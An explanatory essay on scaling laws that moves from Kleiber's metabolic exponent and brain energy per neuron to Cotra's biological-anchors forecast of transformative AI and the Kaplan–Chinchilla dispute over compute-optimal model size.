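Hoehler and colleagues add that animals dominate the data, especially species that are easy to keep in a laboratory. Microbes buried deep in the seabed probably use less than a thousandth of the average energy per gram, but they grow too slowly for researchers to culture and measure them individually. Some of the apparent agreement across life may therefore reflect which organisms biologists have studied. Even so, a universal 3/4 law would hold only if the data were wrong by several orders of magnitude, and these problems are too small to cause an error that large.

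### How sublinear groups form a linear whole

Groups that each follow a sublinear law can together fall along a line with a slope of about 1 if the heavier groups have higher coefficients. In an invented example, three groups each have an exponent of exactly 3/4 and cover four orders of magnitude in mass, and each group begins at the mass where the previous one ends.

| Group | Coefficient | Mass | Metabolic rate |
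|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 10⁴ | 1 to 10³ |
| B | 10 | 10⁴ to 10⁸ | 10⁴ to 10⁷ |
| C | 100 | 10⁸ to 10¹² | 10⁸ to 10¹¹ |

Energy use per unit of mass falls from 1 to 0.1 within each group and jumps back to 1 at each boundary between groups. A line through the middle member of each of the three groups has a slope of exactly 1, and a least-squares line through the smallest, middle and largest members of all three groups has a slope of 0.95.

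Extending group A's line to the middle of group C would predict a rate 100 times too low, even with perfect measurements of group A, because the slope within group A can't be used to work out the size of the jumps between groups. The slope between groups would be 0.75 if the coefficient stayed the same from group to group, and 1.25 if it rose 100-fold at each boundary.

Real coefficients do tend to rise in this way. In 1960 Hemmingsen corrected metabolic rates to a common temperature and fitted separate lines with a slope of 3/4 to single-celled organisms, ectotherms, and mammals and birds. The coefficient was lowest for single-celled organisms and highest for mammals and birds.

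Pooling can also make the slope shallower, as Savage and colleagues argued for birds. In *Metabolic Scaling in Birds and Mammals*, Gavrilov, Golubeva and colleagues (2022) found an exponent of 0.648 for 1,000 bird species pooled. When they divided the birds into three groups, each had a higher exponent: 0.668 for passerines, 0.727 for ostriches and their relatives, and 0.691 for the rest.

Hatton (2019) argues in *Linking scaling laws* that similar scaling within and across groups would be consistent with a single underlying process. Metabolic rate does not show this similarity over the full range of life, but growth comes closer. According to Hoehler and colleagues, Hatton's work found that the maximum rate at which organisms produce new body mass scales with the 3/4 power of body mass from protists (single-celled eukaryotes) to mammals. If so, large organisms convert a smaller share of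 their energy into growth, and a 3/4 law for growth does not imply one for metabolism.

### Shifts at evolutionary transitions

In 2010 John DeLong, Jordan Okie and three other biologists proposed that the exponent changes when the basic design of organisms changes. *Allometric scaling and metabolic ecology of microorganisms and major evolutionary transitions* (Okie, 2011) reprints their study. The study covers prokaryotes, protists and small aquatic animals, all of which feed on organic matter, over about 16 orders of magnitude in mass. The biologists separated measurements of fed organisms (167 species) from those of starved or inactive ones (188 species) and corrected all of them to 20°C.

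Feeding raised metabolic rates but hardly affected the slopes. The exponent was 1.7 to 2.0 for prokaryotes, 1.0 to 1.1 for protists and 0.76 to 0.79 for animals. Three separate lines fitted the data significantly better than one.

The proposed explanation is that two things limit how fast an organism can use energy. One is the number of sites in its membranes where it can make ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. The other is how quickly food and oxygen can reach those sites, which depends on surface area and distance.

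The 2010 study suggests that energy use rises faster than mass in prokaryotes because larger cells have room for more genes. More genes mean more kinds of enzymes, which let the cell use more foods and extract more energy from each. This cannot continue forever, because prokaryotes make ATP in their cell membrane, whose area grows more slowly than the cell's volume.

Protists avoid that limit because they make ATP in mitochondria, structures inside the cell that descend from captured bacteria. A cell with twice the volume can hold twice as many mitochondria, which gives an exponent near 1 until supplies can no longer reach the mitochondria fast enough. Animals avoid this second limit by dividing the body into many small cells. As the body grows, though, it needs a circulatory system, and the supply-network theory then predicts an exponent of about 3/4.

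On this account, each new design removes one constraint but is eventually limited by another. No one could have predicted the slope among protists from the slope among prokaryotes, because mitochondria changed what limited the cell.

The evidence for the mechanism is uneven. Mitochondrial volume rises in proportion to cell volume in yeast and in one species of alga, as the account of protists requires. In prokaryotes, the number of genes grows only as cell mass to the power 0.35. In the five types of prokaryote for which the biologists had data, the number of metabolic reactions grew as genome size to the power 0.62. Together these figures imply that a cell ten times as heavy has about 1.6 times as many reactions, while an exponent of 1.7 to 2.0 means it uses 5 to 10 times as much energy per gram. To explain that increase, each added reaction would have to contribute a great deal.

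The steep exponent for prokaryotes is doubtful for other reasons too. Ilker and colleagues' figure is only 1.11. Part of the gap comes from the fitting method. Ordinary least squares treats mass as exactly known, so errors in mass make the slope too shallow. To correct for this, the 2010 study used reduced major axis regression, which divides the ordinary slope by the correlation between the two variables. But this steepens the line whenever the data scatter, even if the scatter doesn't come from errors in mass. If energy use per gram were unrelated to cell size but varied as widely as cell size does, the true exponent would be 1, but reduced major axis regression would give 1.41. The method would raise the exponent for Ilker and colleagues' prokaryotes from 1.11 to about 1.26. The remaining difference probably reflects the choice of species, since the 2010 study left out archaea and photosynthetic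 bacteria.

*Life's Energy and Information*, a 2020 paper, points to a problem with the measurements. Microbiologists usually measure the metabolic rate of a known mass of bacteria without measuring the size of the cells at the same time. The compilation that supplied the bacterial data for the 2010 study took cell sizes from separate sources, often calculating mass from length. A 20 percent error in all of a cell's dimensions becomes an error of about 70 percent in its mass.

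In the 2010 study, maximum population growth rate rose with cell size among prokaryotes but fell with size among protists and animals. This result supports the study's view of prokaryotes without relying on metabolic measurements. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern for energy use per gram, but it reused the 2010 data, so it is not a separate confirmation.

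A single fit can easily hide such differences. In an earlier analysis, *Energetics, shifting constraints, and the evolution of eukaryotes*, three of the same biologists (DeLong, Okie and Moses, 2009) found an exponent of 1.79 for prokaryotes and 0.92 for single-celled eukaryotes. One line fitted to both groups together, spanning ten orders of magnitude, had a slope of 0.99 and an R² of 0.94, which on its own would look like strong evidence for proportionality.

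### Glazier's case against a universal exponent

The biologist Douglas Glazier rejects the search for a single exponent. In *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law* (2022), he surveyed research from 1900 to 2019 and counted 358 studies that reported significant variation in the exponent and 22 that supported a universal exponent of 3/4.

The count alone is weak evidence, because a study of one unusual species adds to the 358 even though few defenders of the law would expect every species to follow it exactly. Glazier's survey of 642 scaling relationships in 218 animal species is stronger evidence. The exponent differed significantly from 3/4 in 50.2 percent of the relationships, in 72.7 percent of those covering at least two orders of magnitude in mass, and in 88.5 percent of those covering more than 2.5 orders. Wider ranges allow more precise estimates, so smaller departures from 3/4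 can be detected. But if 3/4 were the true value everywhere, a standard test would reject it only about one time in twenty, however wide the range.

The exponent also varies with animals' activity and environment. It is close to 1 in animals that are torpid or exercising as hard as they can, and lower in the same animals at rest. In one freshwater crustacean, populations that live alongside predatory fish have lower exponents than those that do not. Glazier favors a theory in which physical constraints limit the exponent to a range, often about 2/3 to 1, and an animal's needs and environment determine where in that range it falls.

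He sorts his colleagues' reactions by the stages of grief and puts four defenses of the law under "bargaining," but each defense deserves an answer on its merits.

Some defenders of the 3/4 law, including Savage and colleagues, see it as a large-scale pattern. They argue that a single species or family covers a limited range of sizes and has its own peculiarities, so the law should emerge only when a comparison includes many kinds of organisms. Glazier replies that average energy use per gram varies less than 100-fold among major groups whose average masses span about 14 orders of magnitude, while a 3/4 law predicts a difference of about 3,000-fold. This is convincing evidence against a 3/4 law for life as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether 3/4 is a good summary for a narrower set such as mammals.

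Others limit the law to organisms with closed networks of vessels, the organisms that the supply-network theory describes. Glazier objects that these are a small fraction of all species, but that doesn't count against a law with a stated scope. His stronger objection is that reported exponents range from 0.4 or less to 1.2 or more even among vertebrates and vascular plants. Clarke (2025) offers a looser version of the same defense in *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology*. He reports that having even a simple circulatory system is associated with an exponent different from 1, but that the exponent varies from group to group.

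A third defense treats 3/4 as a typical or optimal value around which species vary. Glazier answers that the best-known survey behind this claim drew 72 percent of its relationships from vertebrates, and that 51 percent of its exponents still fell outside the range from 0.7 to 0.8. The mean exponent within species also differs from 3/4 in several large groups. It is 0.67 for snails and their relatives, 0.83 for insects and 0.95 for invertebrates that live in open water.

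More recent data give this defense some support. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Intraspecific Versus Interspecific Scaling of Metabolic Rate*, analyzed 174 species of ectotherms and found an average exponent of 0.760 within species and an exponent of 0.768 across species. But the averages for individual groups ranged from 0.72 for earthworms and their relatives to 0.82 for fish, and Wang and Zhao agree with Glazier that the overall figure comes from averaging over unlike groups. An average near 3/4 is useful for a rough estimate when nothing else is known about a species, but it is a poor substitute for the exponent of a particular group.

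The survey of 642 relationships is the best test of whether exponents converge on 3/4 as samples and size ranges grow. As the range widens, the exponents settle between 0.5 and 1.0 but do not cluster around 0.75. This contradicts the last defense of the 3/4 exponent, which attributes the variation to bad data.

### Flatworms and caterpillars

Measuring one species as it grows removes the differences between species, but the exponent may still change with size. Planarian flatworms are well suited to such measurements because they grow when fed and shrink when starved, ranging between half a millimeter and about 20 millimeters long. One power law with an exponent very close to 3/4 fits their metabolic rate across three orders of magnitude in mass (Thommen, Werner and colleagues, 2019, *Body size-dependent energy storage causes Kleiber’s law scaling of the metabolic rate*).

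The cause is stored energy. Each cell uses about the same amount of energy whatever the worm's size, but larger worms carry more reserves per cell, which add mass without adding much to metabolism. Under a 3/4 law, when a worm's mass grows 1,000-fold, its metabolic rate, and hence its number of cells, grows about 180-fold, so the average mass per cell rises between five- and sixfold. Flatworms have no blood vessels, so the supply-network theory cannot explain their exponent. A 3/4 exponent in an animal therefore does not by itself show that a vascular network produced it.

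Tobacco hornworms, the caterpillars of a large moth, are harder to interpret. They grow about 10,000-fold in mass through five stages separated by molts. In measurements published by Sears and colleagues in 2012, each stage appears to follow its own line with an exponent below 1, and metabolic rate seems to jump at a molt while mass stays the same. This resembles the three invented groups above, but within a single animal's life.

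Biologists disagree about whether the jumps are real. According to Ilker and colleagues, Glazier argued in 2024 for several distinct phases, while Packard argued in 2025 that a single power law with an exponent of about 0.9 describes the data better. Each stage covers only about a tenfold range of body mass, over which exponents of 0.75 and 0.9 differ by a factor of 1.4 in metabolic rate. The data are also noisy, and mass explains only 30 to 50 percent of the variation in energy use per gram within a stage. Biologists can use measurements from young caterpillars to predict the metabolic rate of older ones if Packard is right. But if each molt starts a new regime, as a change of training method might in AI, the prediction also depends on the size of jumps that have not yet happened.

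## Brain energy, neuron counts and an AI forecast built on brain size

A metabolic exponent depends on which measure of size researchers use. They have used at least three for the brain, and the exponent for its energy use ranges from about 0.65 to about 1.

| Measure of size | Exponent of brain energy use |
|---|---|
| Body mass | 0.65 |
| Brain volume | 0.86 |
| Number of neurons | 0.99 |

### Energy per gram and energy per neuron

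Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, collected published measurements of how fast the brains of awake, resting mammals use glucose and oxygen. The glucose data cover ten species (mouse, rat, squirrel, rabbit, cat, macaque, baboon, sheep, goat and human) whose brain volumes span more than three orders of magnitude. Glucose use scaled as brain volume to the power 0.86, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.91, which excludes Kleiber's 3/4. Oxygen use in seven species gave the same exponent with a wider interval, 0.75 to 0.96. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* points out that a brain 100 times larger therefore needs about 50 times the energy. Under Kleiber's law, the increase for a whole body 100 times larger is about 32 times.

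The exponent for body mass comes from the same measurements. Brain size grows roughly as the 3/4 power of body mass, so Karbowski multiplied 0.86, the exponent for brain volume, by 0.75 and got about 0.65. Kleiber's exponent of 3/4 falls between the brain's exponents for brain volume and body mass.

Synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, are about equally dense in small and large brains, so their number grows in proportion to volume. If each synapse used the same amount of energy, the exponent would be 1. Because the exponent is lower than that, Karbowski inferred that the average synapse is less active in a larger brain. A later paper, *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, supports this by estimating that glucose use per synapse could be five or six times lower in the cortex of humans and macaques than in that of rats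 and cats.

Karbowski reached the opposite conclusion for neurons. Older data suggested that neurons are less densely packed in larger brains, and from this he calculated that each neuron must use more energy as the brain grows.

Herculano-Houzel tested this with actual neuron counts in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011). She used Karbowski's energy data for the six species whose neurons her laboratory had counted: mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. Brain mass varies about 3,600-fold among these species and the number of neurons about 1,200-fold, but glucose use per neuron varies only 1.4-fold. A human neuron uses about 5 percent more glucose than a mouse neuron.

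Her exponent for glucose use was 0.873 against brain mass and 0.988 against the number of neurons. These agree because the number of neurons in these species grows as brain mass to the power 0.884, and 0.873 divided by 0.884 is 0.988. A line fitted to her six whole-brain values gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.92 to 1.05 for the neuron exponent, so the data are compatible with glucose use being proportional to the number of neurons.

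### What a human-sized brain would contain

Until the 2000s, most comparative studies assumed that brain size predicts the number of neurons in the same way in all mammals. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory tested this assumption by dissolving brain tissue in detergent, which leaves a liquid full of cell nuclei. The researchers counted the nuclei in small samples, used a stain to find what share came from neurons, and scaled up the results to estimate the total for the whole brain.

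In rodents, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.550, as Herculano-Houzel (2009) reported in *The Human Brain in Numbers*. In primates the exponent is 1.056. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain is 35 times heavier and a primate brain only 11 times heavier. This is because larger rodent brains have larger neurons, counting all their branches, while primate neurons stay about the same size.

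A capybara, the largest living rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. A capuchin monkey has a smaller brain, 52 grams, with 3.7 billion. Scaling each up to a human-sized brain of 1.5 kg gives very different results:

- The capybara's brain would have to grow 20-fold. Under the rodent rule, the number of neurons grows by 20^(1/1.550), or about 6.9, which gives 11 billion.
- The capuchin's brain would have to grow 29-fold. Under the primate rule, the number of neurons grows by 29^(1/1.056), or about 24, which gives 89 billion.

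Herculano-Houzel's own estimates for a brain the size of a human's, from lines fitted to all the species in each group, are 12 billion neurons under the rodent rule and 93 billion under the primate rule. The count for actual human brains was 86 billion, which is close to the primate estimate and about seven times the rodent one.

Neuron count and brain volume also give different predictions for energy use. At Herculano-Houzel's average energy use per neuron, a rodent brain the size of a human brain, with 12 billion neurons, would use about 70 kilocalories a day, compared with about 520 for a human brain. If energy use depended on volume alone, the two brains would use the same amount.

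### Doubts about the sample and the counts

Herculano-Houzel's six species are a poor test of which of these predictions is right, because no rodent brain in the set is close in size to a primate brain. The three rodent brains weigh 0.4 to 5.5 grams, and the three primate brains weigh 87 grams or more. Measuring energy use in a capybara and a capuchin would be a much better test.

Karbowski's larger sample gives a reason to doubt that energy use per neuron is fixed in all mammals. It includes sheep and goats, which are even-toed hoofed mammals. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014) found that this group follows the same rule as rodents in the cortex and cerebellum, which contain most of the brain's neurons. If every neuron used the same amount of energy, a sheep's brain should use far less than a monkey's brain of equal size. The difference could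 be as much as fourfold, judging by the 1.6 billion neurons of the capybara, a rodent, and the 6.4 billion in an 87-gram macaque brain. Two species that far below the rest would have spoiled the fit, but all ten of Karbowski's species lie close to a single line, with an R² of 0.994.

The elephant is another difficult case. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel calculated that an African elephant's brain would have 23 billion neurons under the rodent rule and 241 billion under the primate rule, and she thought the rodent rule more likely to apply. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported a count of 257 billion. That total is close to the primate rule's prediction, but 251 billion of the neurons were in the cerebellum. The cortex had at most 6 billion, compared with 62 billion under the primate rule.

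That distribution also affects energy use, because in Herculano-Houzel's data a neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. Her average per neuron for the whole brain works only where the two kinds occur in the usual proportions. For the elephant, that average gives about 1,500 micromoles of glucose a minute, while separate rates for the cerebellum and the cortex give about 300. The second method is rough, falling about a third short of the measured value for humans, but an error of that size would not explain a fivefold gap.

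The rule for rodents has held up better as the sample has grown. Adding more species, including rabbits and their relatives, lowered the exponent from 1.550 to 1.499, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*. This would raise the capybara-based estimate only from 11 to 12 billion. Afrotherians, the group that includes elephants, had a similar exponent of 1.451 in the species measured, but shrews, moles and their relatives had one of 1.016, close to the primate value. By 2014 the laboratory had covered 41 species, and the exponent for the cortex was 1.087 in primates and 1.688 in all the other groups together.

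That sample had no carnivores, bats or whales. When the laboratory added eight carnivores in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, most of them fitted the rule for non-primates, but the brown bear, ferret and raccoon did not. The rule also fails within a species. In *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (2015), Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues found that mice with larger brains do not have more neurons than other mice.

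The human count is less certain than its wide use suggests. According to Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the figure of 86 billion comes from four male brains, and those data are consistent with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Nobody has explained the gap, and Goriely warns against building scaling laws on such counts. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, got similar results with three techniques in the visual cortex of one chimpanzee, which supports the method. Even 67 billion is more than five times what the rodent rule predicts, so the contrast between rodents and primates holds despite this uncertainty, though the close match between 86 and 93 billion may not.

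### From a brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the human brain to predict the cost of training transformative AI, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She considered several biological reference points, including the computation done by evolution and the information in the genome, but gave the most weight to the brain's own computing power. The calculation below uses her central values.

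1. The human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second.
2. A transformative model needs ten times as many, because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain. That makes 10^16 operations per subjective second, the time in which the model does as much thinking as a person does in one second.
3. Cotra put the number of operations per parameter between 0.1 and 1,000 a second and chose about 30, which gives a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.
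4. The number of data points needed for training is 1,700 × N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. For this model, it comes to 6.5 × 10^14.
5. Each data point takes a certain amount of subjective time, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. It is roughly how long the model must act before the training process can tell whether a change has improved it. For predicting text, this may be the time it takes to read one word. For learning to master new video games, she assumed an hour.
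6. Training compute is the product of operations per second, seconds per data point and number of data points. With a horizon of one second, it is 10^16 × 1 × 6.5 × 10^14, or 6.5 × 10^30 operations.

The same calculation gives 2 × 10^38 with a horizon of one year. Cotra's median estimates also ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 depending on the horizon, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty.

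In step 4, training data grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so a model 1,000 times larger needs only about 250 times as much data. This scaling also magnifies errors in the first step. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as Cotra assumed, the model is ten times larger and needs 6.3 times as much data, so training takes 63 times as much compute.

### Changing the exponent

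Suppose data must instead grow in proportion to parameters, an exponent of 1, which is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues later found for language models. How much the answer changes depends on where the new line meets the old one. GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had published by then, is a realistic starting point. It had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, each of which can count as one data point.

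| What stays fixed | Training compute, exponent 0.8 | Training compute, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's coefficient of 1,700 | 6.5 × 10^30 | 5.1 × 10^33 |
| The data her formula requires at GPT-3's size | 6.5 × 10^30 | 2.9 × 10^31 |
| The data GPT-3 actually used | 1.2 × 10^30 | 5.1 × 10^30 |

Changing the exponent but not the coefficient multiplies the answer by almost 800. This overstates the problem, because the two lines then meet only at a model size of one parameter, and the error builds up over more than 14 orders of magnitude. If the lines meet at GPT-3's size instead, the extrapolation covers 3.2 orders of magnitude and the answer rises by a factor of 4.4.

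The bottom row shows how an error in the coefficient can hide an error in the exponent. Cotra's formula requires 1.7 trillion data points for a model of GPT-3's size, between five and six times what GPT-3 used. A steeper line through GPT-3's data therefore gives an answer close to her original one.

### What became of the forecast

Cotra combined the compute requirement with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress (how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result). This gave a date in the 2050s for transformative AI. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040.

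In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that the forecast had identified the right driver of progress but that its date no longer seemed plausible. He attributed the error mainly to Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected training to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the research group Epoch AI later estimated the gain at about 200 percent. She had relied mostly on one study of image classifiers and wrote that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

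With smaller errors elsewhere, effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700. At her expected growth rate, the 4.4-fold increase from changing the data exponent would have delayed the forecast by only 14 months.

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had earlier criticized Cotra for treating growth rates as single fixed numbers, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that an elaborate model could depend on one or two poorly supported inputs. Alexander thought both criticisms were right.

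He was less critical of the biological part of the forecast. He thought the highest and lowest anchors canceled out, so the average landed near the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, but he said this might have been luck. He also argued that the choice of horizon matters little when AI has about twelve orders of magnitude of compute to cover. That is hard to accept, because Cotra's estimates for short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude, which would take almost seven years to cover even at the faster growth rate.

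A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), argues that the compute requirement was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The revised date of 2030 can't settle this disagreement because it is itself a forecast, and it combines a corrected rate of compute growth with a compute requirement still derived from the brain.

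## Training compute and model size

In AI, the plot most like Kleiber's shows the training compute at which each model size is optimal. For any compute budget, one model size gives the lowest loss. A smaller model lacks capacity, and a larger one uses up the budget before it has been trained on enough text. As the budget C grows, this compute-optimal size grows roughly as C^a, where a is the allocation exponent.

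The resemblance between Kleiber's law and the compute-optimal line is limited because Kleiber measured real animals, while the line gives the model size that minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute. Real models can lie far from that line. Metabolic rate is also energy per unit of time, while training compute is the total for a training run.

### Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found an allocation exponent of 0.73, which leaves an exponent of 0.27 for data. Most of the extra data would go into larger batches (the text a model processes between parameter updates), and the number of updates would hardly grow. They suggested that model size might matter more than the amount of data.

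Developers then built ever larger models without adding training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and MT-NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly as many as the smaller GPT-3.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that their equations would eventually contradict one another. Their rule for avoiding overfitting required data to grow as C^0.54, an exponent about twice the one in their rule for using compute efficiently. They estimated that the predictions would fail at or before about 9 × 10^23 operations and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. Within about two years, training Gopher had used roughly two-thirds of that compute.

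Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models in 2022, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. They estimated the exponent in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.50.
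- They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. The exponent was 0.49.
- They fitted the standard loss formula to the final results of all the runs. The exponent was 0.46.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent, and did better on nearly every other task. This was a demanding test of the recommended model size because the compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine used in the second method. It was a weaker test of the exponent because two models trained with the same budget cannot show how the optimal size changes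 with compute.

For Chinchilla's compute budget, Kaplan's fitted law gives an optimum of about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Gopher was already much smaller, and Chinchilla's success showed that the best size was smaller than Gopher.

The two exponents lead to very different plans for a thousandfold increase in compute.

| | Kaplan | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation exponent | 0.73 | 0.50 |
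| Growth in parameters | 155-fold | 32-fold |
| Growth in training tokens | 6.5-fold | 32-fold |
| Exponent of training compute against model size | 1.37 | 2 |

The last row puts size on the horizontal axis, as Kleiber did. If parameter count N grows as C^a, where C is training compute, then C grows as N^(1/a). This exponent is above 1 for both Kaplan and Chinchilla, while Kleiber's is below 1. Under a 3/4 law, an animal 1,000 times heavier uses about 180 times the energy. A model with 1,000 times the parameters needs about 13,000 times the training compute by Kaplan's exponent and a million times by Chinchilla's.

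Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so compute per parameter is about 6D. It rises with model size because larger compute-optimal models are trained on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters on 21 trillion.

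### Deriving the exponent

The standard loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, leads directly to an allocation exponent.

1. With compute fixed, C = 6ND means that a developer who makes the model 1 percent larger must cut the data by about 1 percent.
2. The larger model lowers the parameter term, A/N^α, by about α percent of its value. The smaller dataset raises the data term, B/D^β, by about β percent of its value.
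3. At the best size, the gain and the loss are equal, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
4. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The allocation exponent is therefore β/(α + β), and the exponent for data is α/(α + β). If α equals β, both exponents are 1/2. The coefficients A and B set the height of the line, and so how many tokens per parameter the best model is trained on, but they don't affect the line's slope.

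A larger β means the loss falls faster as data grows, yet it shifts compute toward parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* notes a similar apparent contradiction in Kaplan's results, where data had the larger loss exponent but most new compute went into model size. This can happen because, when the data term in the formula shrinks quickly, a modest increase in data is enough to keep it in balance with the parameter term, and the rest of the budget can go into the model.

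### How the parameter count changes the slope

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters out of their model sizes. These parameters form the tables that turn each token and its position into numbers the network can process. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because the remaining parameters gave cleaner trends. Pearce and Song traced most of the disagreement with Chinchilla to this choice in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024).

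If a network keeps the same proportions as it grows, its embeddings increase with its width and its other parameters with the cube of its width. Writing N for the parameters outside the embeddings, Pearce and Song fitted the totals for Chinchilla's models with

total parameters = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

Embeddings make up more than 80 percent of a model's total parameters when it has a million non-embedding parameters, half when it has about 10 million, and less than 5 percent when it has a billion.

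In the smallest models, the total parameter count grows only as the cube root of the non-embedding count that Kaplan used. If the loss falls with the total count at exponent α, it falls with Kaplan's count at exponent α/3. The allocation exponent, which describes how the optimal model size grows with compute, is then β/(α/3 + β). With α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, this is 0.76 instead of 0.51. As models grow and the embeddings become negligible, the exponent returns to 0.51.

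Pearce and Song then simulated Kaplan's study using Chinchilla's loss formula. Over Kaplan's range of model sizes, they obtained an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings. Kaplan's 0.73 was therefore close to the local exponent at the small end of a curve, much as 2/3 describes small mammals better than large ones.

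*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (October 2026) reported the effect again, using four compute budgets from 3 × 10^17 to 10^19 operations. The input and output vocabulary tables made up 15 to 67 percent of the parameters, and the fitted exponent depended on which of these tables the researchers counted.

| Parameters counted | Allocation exponent | Tokens per parameter at the largest budget |
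|---|---|---|
| No vocabulary tables | 0.75 | 4.7 |
| Output table only | 0.62 | 4.1 |
| Both tables | 0.56 | 3.5 |

All three rows come from the same training runs, and R² was about 0.996 for each, so the quality of the fit doesn't show which count to use. A second fitting method gave similar exponents. With any one of the four budgets left out, the exponent in the bottom row stayed between 0.53 and 0.62, a smaller range than the choice of count produced.

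When everything is counted, the exponent is close to Chinchilla's, but the best spiking models are trained on about 4 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. A developer who combined the exponent from one kind of model with the token ratio from the other would still choose the wrong model size.

### Warm-up and tuning

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) ran experiments to find the causes of the discrepancies. They approximated Kaplan's setup with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected it step by step. They did more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text.

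| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the output layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting values are near 0.88, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured before they adjusted for their fixed batch size and arrived at 0.73.

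Kaplan's count of operations omitted the output layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. This understated the compute by about 10 percent in Porian and colleagues' largest models and about 90 percent in their smallest.

The second correction concerns the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate, or size of each adjustment to the parameters, gradually rises. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For small models, that was longer than the whole compute-optimal run should have been, so they had to train on extra text to finish it. This inflated the estimate of the best amount of data at low compute. Because the estimate started too high, the best amount of data seemed to grow little as compute increased, and nearly all additional compute appeared to belong in model size.

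Batch size caused a similar problem. Every batch held about 524,000 tokens, so the smallest models got only a few hundred updates in a compute-optimal run.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the disagreement. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, but Kaplan's schedule suited runs of about 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs ended with the rate still high. Matching the decay to each run lowered the loss but moved the exponent by only about 0.03. Porian and colleagues then reached 0.50 with no decay. In Pearce and Song's small experiments, different schedules gave exponents between 0.46 and 0.49 once each model had a suitable learning rate. The schedule therefore seems to explain little of the disagreement.

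The errors that mattered shrank as models grew, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Kaplan's unadjusted law, extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, gives a best size of nearly 4 trillion parameters. Porian and colleagues' tuned experiments predicted Chinchilla's 70 billion to within 15 percent, even though the largest budget in their fit was more than 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. This is good evidence that small experiments can predict the best size of a much larger model if researchers tune the small models as carefully as the large ones.

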